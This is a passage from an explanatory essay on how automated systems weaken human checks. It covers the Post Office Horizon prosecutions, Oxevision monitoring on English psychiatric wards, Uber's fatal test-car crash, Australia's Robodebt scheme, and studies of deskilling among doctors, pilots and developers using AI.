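The Post Office Horizon case shows how far an organisation can trust a record over the people it describes. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches across the United Kingdom. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most local branches, entered each transaction at the counter, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference.

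Horizon could not detect theft. A shortfall looked the same on the screen whether someone had taken money, made a mistake at the counter or run into a software fault. At a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, one fault froze the screen while a subpostmaster was confirming an £8,000 cash delivery. Each further press of the enter key recorded another delivery, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

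Subpostmasters told the Post Office that the figures were wrong. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched a £2,000 shortfall double while she followed the helpline's instructions. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having such problems. For years, the Post Office also wrongly denied that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely.

At the end of each accounting period, subpostmasters had to confirm Horizon's figures before they could carry on trading. Someone with an unexplained shortfall could pay it, dispute it through a helpline that rarely resolved the problem, or declare cash that wasn't there. Many signed a false declaration to keep the branch open, which made it look as though they agreed with Horizon's record. The Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting.

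According to the Law Gazette, more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. In 2010, a jury convicted one of them, Seema Misra, of stealing £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Shortly before her trial, the Post Office's legal department had received a report on a Horizon bug that caused errors in branch accounts, but nobody gave it to her lawyers.

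A system can be right almost all the time and still be bad evidence in the cases that reach court. Suppose that 10,000 branches file monthly accounts and the software creates a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000, or 12 a year. If subpostmasters also commit 12 thefts of that size a year, half of the people investigators pursue are innocent, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever investigators pick out unusual results and judge them by the system's general reputation.

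In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's and Hamilton's, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. Some cases remain unresolved. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) covers the cases of about 100 subpostmasters whom the government's benefits department prosecuted with the Post Office's support.

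### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made it harder for the subpostmasters to defend themselves. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1995, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on dropping this rule. The Post Office replied that the rule was "somewhat onerous", as Computer Weekly revealed in 2021. The repeal took effect in 2000.

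Courts then relied on a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but a defendant who blamed the software first had to produce some evidence of a fault. The Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of that evidence.

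Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters. Prosecutors could often satisfy it with a statement from someone who knew the system, and Fujitsu employees were willing to vouch for Horizon in court. The Post Office's failure to disclose known faults probably did more damage than the presumption. Still, a duty to prove reliability would have given the defence a reason to ask how Fujitsu knew that Horizon worked.

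The government asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing section 69 back, and in March she proposed a milder version. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it after the minister, Baroness Levitt, promised to address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

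Ministers in successive governments have objected that almost every prosecution uses some computer evidence, so a general duty to prove its reliability would cause delays. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, answered that France, Germany and India are stricter and their criminal courts still function. Those countries have different legal systems, which limits the comparison. But the March amendment largely met the objection, since it required proof only when someone reasonably challenged the evidence.

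The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that it approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft was meant to promote compliance with existing hearsay law. If a computer's output depends on information a person supplied, prosecutors must already prove under that law that the information was accurate. This seems to address bad data more than bad software, which was Horizon's main fault.

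The presumption still applied in late 2026. The Victims and Courts Act became law without the amendment, and *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the hearsay rules. Even if the draft comes into force, procedural rules probably can't abolish a common-law presumption. Lord Arbuthnot accepted the minister's approach but complained that it left the "absurdity" in place.

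### Keeping a record open to challenge

People who were present can write a short account before they see the draft. A doctor might note the main problem, the decision and anything important that nobody said aloud. This gives a reviewer something independent to compare with the draft, as when police officers write their accounts before watching their footage. The account should stay as first written even if the recording later contradicts it.

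An obvious objection is that these accounts take time. If a note normally takes five minutes, a scribe that saves 10% saves 30 seconds, and a 30-second account uses up the saving. If the scribe saves 30%, a minute of the saving is left. To limit the time spent, an organisation could ask for accounts only in serious cases, such as a police use of force or a child-protection visit, and in a random sample of the rest. No trial of AI scribes has yet established how many errors such accounts would catch.

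The organisation should also keep the first draft and the source audio, because each comparison answers a different question.

| Comparison | What the differences reveal |
|---|---|
| Audio and first draft | What the tool left out, changed or invented |
| First draft and signed record | What the reviewer changed |
| Audio and signed record | Which errors survived the review |

Without the audio, nobody can tell whether a false statement in a signed note came from the software or from the patient. But recordings of medical appointments and family visits are sensitive, and keeping them forever would create a new risk. A sensible limit is the period in which someone could realistically complain or appeal, extended if the record is already in dispute. Audio also misses whatever happened silently, so it can't replace the written account.

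Keeping records is useless if the people affected can't see them. Horizon had an audit log with much more detail than the branch accounts, but the Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining it. Parallel Parliament reports that Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked in the March debate how someone could contest a computer error without proper access to the system behind it. This lack of access is the main weakness of any arrangement in which the accused must find the fault.

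People need to be able to dispute a record without proving a technical fault. They should be able to see what it contains about them and give their own version, and someone other than the record's author should check both against the source. Once a person has given a specific reason to doubt the system's output, an organisation that controls the system and wants to rely on that output should have to show that it is sound. In the meantime, anyone who opens the record should see that it is in dispute.

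Somebody also has to count the disputes. Each subpostmaster who rang the helpline had only one branch's figures and couldn't know about the others. The Post Office had all their complaints, and a simple tally by type of fault might have shown that people who had never met were describing the same problem.

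## How does an extra check come to replace the old one?

Substitution happens when a tool introduced as an extra check replaces an existing human one. Unlike careless checking, which the person could still improve, substitution removes the human check altogether. Managers can cause it by abolishing the human check. It can also happen by drift, when the rule stays in force but staff gradually stop following it because the tool seems to do the same thing. Drift is harder to spot because the written procedure still describes a check that nobody makes.

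Oxevision, a camera system in the bedrooms of English psychiatric wards, is an unusually well-documented case of drift. Its maker, formerly Oxehealth, is now called LIO, and some hospitals use that name for the system too. About half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these wards, have used Oxevision. Since 2025, the Lampard Inquiry has been taking evidence about it. This public inquiry is examining more than 2,000 deaths of people under the care of Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023.

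### What the camera can tell staff

An infrared-sensitive camera films the bedroom day and night, and staff look at a screen elsewhere on the ward. They can use the system to take a patient's pulse and breathing rate without going in. The software also tracks movement and raises an alert when it detects possible trouble. On one Essex ward, an alert went off whenever a patient had been in the bathroom for more than three minutes, and staff then had to check in person.

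The camera does not cover the bathroom, so the software can register that someone has gone in but not what happens next. A nurse cannot tell from a pulse reading that a patient is frightened or has just had a bad phone call. An alert helps the patient only if somebody walks to the room.

Oxevision was meant to supplement in-person observations. Staff see each patient at intervals that depend on the risk, from about once an hour to constant watching, and they are supposed to talk to the patient as well as confirm that she is safe. Tammy Smith, whose daughter Sophie Alderman died in an Essex hospital in 2022 while under Oxevision monitoring, told the inquiry that patients need someone to ask "Are you OK? Do you need anything?" (quoted in Patient Safety Learning, *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks*, 2026).

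Observations may also "disturb patients' sleep", according to the written procedure of Oxford Health, one of the first trusts to try the system. A nurse who can confirm from a screen at 3 a.m. that someone is breathing doesn't have to open the door and risk waking them. That is a good reason to install the camera, but the camera also gives staff their first experience of a check they can make without getting up.

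### A safety net in writing

From the start, the trusts' own documents ruled out replacing the required observations with Oxevision. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), North East London's procedure described Oxevision as a "safety net" between those observations, which staff were to continue as usual. East London's guidelines contained a similar rule.

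Before expanding its pilot, North East London also wrote a safety report. One risk it listed was that the member of staff using the system might not act when a patient's location or activity posed a danger. The trust rated that risk acceptable and concluded that there were "no high-level risks identified".

Even where a rule forbids replacing the old check with the new one, the old check takes just as long. Suppose a ward has 18 patients on hourly observations, and checking each one takes two minutes in person or ten seconds on a screen. The round takes 36 minutes of every hour on foot and three minutes on the screen. These figures are invented, but the difference is likely to tempt staff on any short-staffed ward, and most of the time they will find that everyone is safe whichever round they do.

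The alerts can also wear staff down, because many ordinary showers last more than three minutes. If each of the 18 patients sets off the bathroom alert twice a day, staff have to make 36 extra visits, nearly all to people who are washing. They would soon learn to assume that nothing is wrong when the alert goes off, for much the same reasons that people stop checking a tool that is usually right.

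### The death of Morgan-Rose Hart

Morgan-Rose Hart was autistic and hoped to become a vet. Shortly after her 18th birthday, she moved from children's services to Chelmer Ward, an adult ward in Harlow run by Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust. Over the next three weeks, staff reduced her observations from constant to hourly.

On the afternoon of 6 July 2022, Oxevision alerted staff that Morgan-Rose Hart was in the bathroom area. *Morgan-Rose Hart*, an account from Doughty Street Chambers, where her mother's barrister practises, reports that the alert was reset without anyone going to see her, against trust policy. Staff found her unresponsive more than 50 minutes later. She died on 12 July, and an inquest jury concluded that neglect had contributed to her death.

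The hourly observations had failed as well. Staff last saw her in person at about 14:06, did not try to see her again until 16:20, and falsified the records for the time in between. The jury also found that staff were observing patients mainly through Oxevision, in breach of policy, and that most of the ward's staff had no training in the system.

In December 2023 the coroner sent the trust a report on preventing future deaths, which the charity Patient Safety Learning has summarised. The coroner wrote that entries on the observation sheets should have raised the concern that some staff were using Oxevision instead of face-to-face observations, and that "this remains a concern". But nurses in charge had signed off the sheets as appropriate, even though the sheets contained no record of therapeutic engagement with patients.

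The ward would not necessarily have been safer without the camera. With hourly observations, staff should have seen her at about 15:06 and 16:06. The alert came before 15:30, so even if staff had kept perfectly to that schedule, the next visit could have been more than half an hour after the alert. The system gave staff a warning that hourly observations would not have given them, but nobody acted on it, and the hourly observations failed that afternoon too.

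It is also unclear whether the camera caused staff to stop making their rounds. People can falsify observation records on a ward without a camera. The Lampard Inquiry's *Opening Statement of Counsel to the Inquiry* (2026) previews evidence from a reporter who worked undercover on the Essex trust's wards in spring 2022. The reporter described agency staff sleeping during observations and questioned whether some recorded observations had taken place. Staff may already have been neglecting the rounds, and the camera may have made that easier.

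Other evidence suggests that alerts went unanswered on more than one ward. Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died in the trust's care in 2021. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* quotes a lawyer for her family, who said that staff had muted alerts and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026) reports that other witnesses also described staff muting alerts or turning them down.

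The inquiry also heard that five patients under Oxevision monitoring at the trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. EconoTimes points out that this number doesn't show that the system caused any of the deaths. A stronger conclusion would require knowing how many patients the trust monitored, how ill they were, and how many similar patients died on wards without cameras.

### How other trusts responded

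The inquiry asked other trusts about Oxevision to find out whether the problems were limited to Essex. One of its stated concerns was that staff might be using the system "covertly or informally as a substitute for required staffing or in-person observations". The trusts had made very different decisions about where to use it.

| Trust | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| North East London | Ended use on most wards but kept it in seclusion rooms and crisis assessment suites |
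| Oxford Health | Expanded to 25 of its 26 mental health wards |
| East London | Used it on 13 wards, only in seclusion areas |
| South London and Maudsley | No longer used it, because the rooms that had it closed or the patient left |
| Leicestershire | Ran a trial and decided against a wider rollout |

The North East London trust had installed the system in all bedrooms on 13 wards by mid-2024. When the contract came up for renewal, the trust asked an internal group to review the system. In July 2025 the reviewers recommended ending its use in bedrooms and phasing out its remaining uses. They found too little evidence that the system achieved what the trust had bought it for, little evidence that patients had given free and informed consent, and significant safety concerns.

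Six months later, another paper at the same trust recommended keeping the cameras in seclusion rooms and in the suites where staff assess people the police have brought in. Treating these rooms differently makes some sense. Taking the pulse of someone who is very distressed and may lash out is difficult and sometimes dangerous, so the camera gives staff information they might not otherwise get. In an ordinary bedroom, it mostly gives them part of what they would learn by knocking on the door, and they are probably more tempted to use it instead of knocking.

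East London uses Oxevision only in seclusion rooms, but its director of nursing still told the inquiry of an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation".

Oxford Health, by contrast, started with six rooms in 2017 and kept expanding, although it said in its report on the pilot that the supplier needed to be more open and that testing had to stop twice. Patients have to opt in before staff switch the camera on, but clinicians can override the wishes of someone who lacks the capacity to decide. A later analysis found that staff and patients were generally positive, but it was limited in scope and "hindered by the loss of Trust clinical systems", so the trust expanded without good data on outcomes.

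The Essex trust has kept the system but now leaves the camera off unless the patient gives informed consent. According to *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), a summary by Stop Oxevision, a campaign group of former patients and others, the trust considered a pause after the health ombudsman upheld a patient's complaint in March 2026 and chose to continue with tighter controls. Opt-in consent protects privacy and reduces the number of patients on the screen, but it doesn't stop staff from skipping their visits to the patients who consent.

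In the inquiry's summary, no trust reports how many in-person observations its staff made before and after installation. North East London introduced bedroom monitoring on three wards in March 2023, two more in October and another eight in the first half of 2024. For about a year, it could have compared the number of observations on wards with cameras and wards still waiting for them. It could perhaps have counted them using corridor footage or door sensors, since the Essex case shows that observation sheets can't be trusted for this.

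### Does the system prevent harm?

If Oxevision prevented many injuries and deaths, a trust might reasonably accept some loss of in-person contact. Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, told the inquiry in October 2025 that Oxevision had played a critical role in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward. She cited 1,774 incidents in which it had helped staff respond when patients could have come to serious harm, and said it saved staff time on paperwork. She accepted that the platform "may not be suitable for everyone".

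The figure of 1,774 shows that staff act on alerts, which matters after the Essex evidence. But it doesn't show how many of those patients would have come to harm without the camera. Some would have been fine, and staff would have reached others on their next round. The count also leaves out any harm that occurred because staff watching a screen missed something they would have noticed on a visit. A fair test has to compare total harm on wards with the system with that on similar wards without it.

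Researchers disagree about the studies that attempt such a comparison. NHS England, which runs England's health service, asked for a systematic review, and the reviewers concluded that current evidence "does not support the use of surveillance technologies" on mental health wards to improve safety or care, or to reduce costs. In July 2026 the inquiry heard from two biostatisticians about the academic literature. GMJ News' *Mental Health Monitoring Tech Lacks Clinical Evidence, UK Inquiry Finds* (2026) reports expert testimony that no peer-reviewed clinical trial has shown that Oxevision prevents harm.

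There is also a dispute over a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. A critique that Stop Oxevision lists among its papers argues that the pooled results show no statistically significant association between Oxevision and four of five measures of patient safety. This is limited evidence against the system, because small studies can easily miss a real benefit. The result for the fifth measure is also limited evidence for the system, because if it had no effect and the five measures were independent, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁵).

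So the camera's benefit has been neither proven nor disproven. A trust that lets the camera replace the existing in-person check is giving up something with a known purpose for something whose effect nobody has measured well.

### National guidance and the October 2026 hearings

NHS England wrote to mental health trusts about these systems in September 2023, and in 2025 it published *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, which addresses substitution quite directly. Under it, trusts should not introduce technology specifically to reduce the time staff spend with patients, and should never treat it as a "solution" to low staffing. They should not apply it to everyone on a ward as a "blanket approach". If they still want to buy a technology when the evidence is thin, they should run a trial and have it independently evaluated before a full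 rollout.

In the most useful passage of its principles, NHS England asks trusts to test whether a tool really frees up time, and then whether staff spend that time with patients. A trust that followed this advice would have a decent chance of noticing drift. The principles would also have required a fresh assessment each time a trust extended the technology to a new kind of ward, which is when its use grows from a pilot in one seclusion room to a camera in every bedroom.

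They are only guidance, though, and trusts have not had to prove that they comply. In *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), Stop Oxevision complains that national bodies have kept passing responsibility to one another. The group says its own review of trusts' practice led NHS England to refer ten trusts to the Care Quality Commission, the regulator of health and social care. If so, unpaid former patients did the monitoring that the system's owners and regulators should have done.

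Baroness Lampard, who chairs the inquiry, considered at the October 2026 hearings whether to make recommendations before her final report. She said she would do so if she identified issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety". On 20 October Peter Mant, a barrister for more than 70 bereaved families, asked her to recommend suspending Oxevision across England, arguing that staff had relied on it instead of visits. Brenda Campbell, representing other families, asked for an end to its use in bedrooms and on wards. Campaigners were still pressing for a decision the next day.

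Suspending the camera system would remove the temptation to watch a screen instead of visiting patients, but it wouldn't by itself make staff do their rounds. If staff were already falsifying observations for other reasons, a ward without cameras could have the same neglected rounds and no alerts. Anyone who switches the system off would need to check that the visits resume.

### Uber's second operator

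Psychiatric wards are unusual workplaces, so it helps to look for the same pattern elsewhere. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its report on the crash in November 2019.

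The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator was supposed to take over in such a situation, but her phone was streaming a television programme and she had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

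Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The second sat in the passenger seat and recorded what happened whenever the driver intervened. After the crash, Uber told reporters that it had dropped the second person because it could do this annotation later from the car's logs. The logs were enough for the annotation, but a colleague in the next seat also discourages the driver from watching television and may look up and shout a warning. Uber did not replace these safeguards because they had never been part of the job description.

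The investigators concluded that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one and took away a safeguard against automation complacency. Uber had a camera inside the car that filmed the operator, in place of a second person who could have intervened. Reviewing the footage could have made up for some of the loss, but managers rarely did so.

Over many trips, a second operator would probably have noticed the driver watching a phone and objected, or the driver would never have started watching it with someone else in the car. It is less certain that a second operator would have seen Herzberg in time to save her life, because someone typing notes on a laptop might have missed her too.

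Uber also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, to prevent the two systems from interfering with each other. In simulations described in the report, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed of impact to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was simulating its own product, so the results deserve some caution, but the margin is large. The old check in this case was a machine, so a new system can replace an old check simply because an organisation assumes it covers the same risks, even if no one is tired or inattentive.

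### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme replaced the old check deliberately. The government's benefits agency, Centrelink, had long compared the income people reported every fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. When the two didn't match, a compliance officer investigated and could ask an employer for payslips. Staff handled about 20,000 of these cases a year.

From 2015 the government moved to an automated process to save money. The system sent the person a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't produce payslips that were sometimes years old, the system divided their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt. At its height the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

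For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the whole year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and issues a demand for repayment. A compliance officer with the payslips would see at once that the person had reported their income correctly.

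The government deliberately removed the officer's investigation, so no one had to become complacent for the check to disappear. It left the recipient to disprove the debt, as the Post Office had done with subpostmasters. Compliance officers had sometimes used averaging before 2015, but the new scheme applied it automatically and on a huge scale.

The decision was only partly open. Ministers announced the savings publicly, but the royal commission that investigated the scheme found that the proposal put to Cabinet did not mention averaging, although government lawyers had already advised that debts calculated this way would not be lawful without new legislation. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The commission's 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

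An open decision to drop a check is easier to challenge than gradual drift. Because the agency's change was deliberate, lawyers and journalists could establish what it had stopped doing and contest it. On Chelmer Ward, the jury had to work out from CCTV and falsified sheets that the check was no longer being done.

### Which steps do the damage?

In all three cases, an organisation treated the old check as one narrow task that a machine could do: confirming that a patient was safe in her room, annotating a test drive or calculating a debt. The tool then made the human check look slow or expensive. The human check weakened or ended, and nobody measured what else was lost with it. Later, the tool made a mistake or staff ignored its warning, and no one was left who could correct the error.

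The evidence is strongest for the end of that sequence. Redoing the arithmetic in Robodebt shows that an officer with payslips would have stopped a false debt. The inquest jury and the American investigators each linked a missing check to a death, but they were judging single events with no comparison case.

There is much less evidence that introducing a tool causes people to gradually stop making a check they are still supposed to make. Experiments show that people with other work to do miss more of a reliable system's failures, which makes this plausible. On the wards, though, understaffing and a habit of falsifying records could have produced the same neglect. The idea that organisations lose a check because they define it too narrowly is an interpretation. Uber's explanation for dropping the second operator supports it well, but the ward evidence supports it only loosely.

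Even if a tool does cause some drift, it may still be worth having. Suppose that in-person observations alone would catch a share *a* of emergencies in time, and that the tool, with staff responding to it, would independently catch a share *b*. Together they catch:

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If staff observations catch 60% of cases (*a*) and the tool catches 50% (*b*), a ward with both catches 80%. If the observations then weaken, the ward loses the whole benefit of the tool once *a* falls to (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 20%. Adding the tool would therefore do net harm only if the observations lost more than two thirds of their original catch rate.

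That margin depends almost entirely on how people respond to the alert. If they respond to only half of the alerts, *b* drops to 25%, and the break-even point for the rounds rises to about 47%. The ward is then worse off once the observations lose a little over a fifth of their value. These numbers are made up, and they leave out everything a visit does for a patient besides catching emergencies. But both problems occurred together on Chelmer Ward, where staff were replacing visits with the screen and resetting the alert that was supposed to make the screen worth watching.

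## Do people lose the skill needed to supervise?

An organisation can keep a human check in place while its staff lose the ability to do it well. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In deskilling, people lose a skill because they practise it less. In "upskilling inhibition", trainees never acquire the skill because the tool does the work they would have learned from.

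People can also keep a skill but not use it while the tool is on. The radiologists who looked less often at cancers that the AI had marked as clear presumably still knew what a cancer looks like. If they had only stopped using the skill, their performance should recover almost at once when the tool is switched off. Recovering a lost skill would take practice, and people who never acquired it would need to be taught.

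### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the live video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the tool on for some days and off for others. The study compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

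Before the tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations done on days without it (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations that met the study's criteria rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The doctors weren't necessarily busier, since screening had stopped, but they may have been seeing different patients. The researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, so they could only partly adjust for differences between patients.

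The results with the tool switched on also give reason to doubt that doctors lost skill. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, lower than their unaided rate before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would be low both with and without AI. A loss of skill could also explain both low rates, but it would have to be large enough to cancel the tool's usual benefit.

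The decline was also much larger among the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 male doctors, whose rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Some of the high starting rates may have been due to chance, in which case they would have fallen anyway.

Even if AI did cause the decline, three months is a short time to lose a skill. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their examinations without the tool. The researchers themselves argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time. They use this argument to rule out other changes over time, but it also counts against deskilling. Perhaps the doctors had got used to the tool's markings and paid less attention on days without them. The researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating in a December 2025 reply to letters about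 the paper.

### Did later studies find the same decline?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

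| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first, so the tool had little lasting effect on their skill. In both groups, the margin of error rules out a fall as large as the Polish study estimated, though the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

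The studies also tested different situations, in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the tool is gone. If so, it would look more like the doctors had stopped using a skill than lost it, but nobody has tested this by following the same doctors through both situations.

The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Unaided detection held steady among doctors with low starting rates and improved among those with high ones. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers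 of the tool. Doctors also tend to improve over three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

In the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about these data, suggests that the tool may draw attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. If so, doctors were failing to use a skill while the tool was on, and a study of their unaided work would miss the problem. But the researchers matched patients rather than randomising them, so the groups may have differed in ways that matching didn't account for.

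A much larger American study is more reassuring. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the health service for military veterans randomly chose which hospitals would get the tool first. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 hospitals with the tool and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without it. Cancer detection did not differ significantly. The figures for hospitals with the tool include examinations in which doctors left it off, so any deskilling was too small to cancel the overall gain during the study.

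Sánchez classes the Polish result as an early signal. Given the later studies, even that may be slightly generous.

### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In a 1971 study, researchers trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their ability to handle the controls had held up well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

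Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found a similar split among pilots who had never stopped flying. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and turned off different parts of the automation. Most could still fly by hand with few serious errors, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) turned off.

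The pilots did worse at the thinking tasks. None of them practised navigating without the flight computer, and only one got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Nearly all of them could still operate the older radio equipment, so their trouble was keeping track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that this is "flat-out intellectual work".

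The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But when the altimeter was faulty, only 11 of the 16 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Someone supervising an AI tool could similarly sense that an answer is odd but be unable to work out what is wrong with it.

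Nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, so the experiment can't prove that automation made them worse. They also lacked the advice a copilot would normally give. The 1971 study shows that the thinking skills fade faster, though its participants had stopped flying altogether.

Pilots may be able to keep those skills by closely following what the automation does. In the simulator, they were thinking about something other than the flight about 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight. Alternatively, people who are easily distracted may simply navigate worse.

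### Learning with the tool on

Experienced doctors and pilots had the skill before they started using the tool. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when people use AI while learning something new. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, randomly gave half of them an AI assistant, and then quizzed everyone on the library.

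The developers with AI scored an average of 50%, and those without it scored 67%. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, the gap was largest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails, which is a skill people need to review AI-written code. The developers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

How much developers learned seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use, three of which preserved learning. In those three, developers asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, asked for explanations along with the code, or had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code. Developers who handed over the whole task, or kept asking the assistant to fix their errors, learned less.

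That sounds like good advice for trainees, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the overall gap. The developers chose their own approaches, and only a few used each one. The more curious or capable developers might have learned more whichever approach they chose. The experiment also lasted only one short session, so it can't show whether those who learned less would have caught up after a few weeks on the job.

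*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that people perform better while using AI but show no gain or do worse later without it. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies' usage data record what people produce with the tool, not what they could do alone.

Developers' own accounts are more positive. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft in which 36.9% described taking on work previously beyond them, and some said they had learned new skills with AI. This doesn't contradict the experiment, because someone can build more with a tool and still be poor at telling when its work is wrong, and a survey is unlikely to reveal that weakness.

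### Which skills can people afford to lose?

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish paper, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change in doctors' skills "skill reallocation". They argue that a doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. Few people worry that calculators have made them worse at long division for a similar reason.

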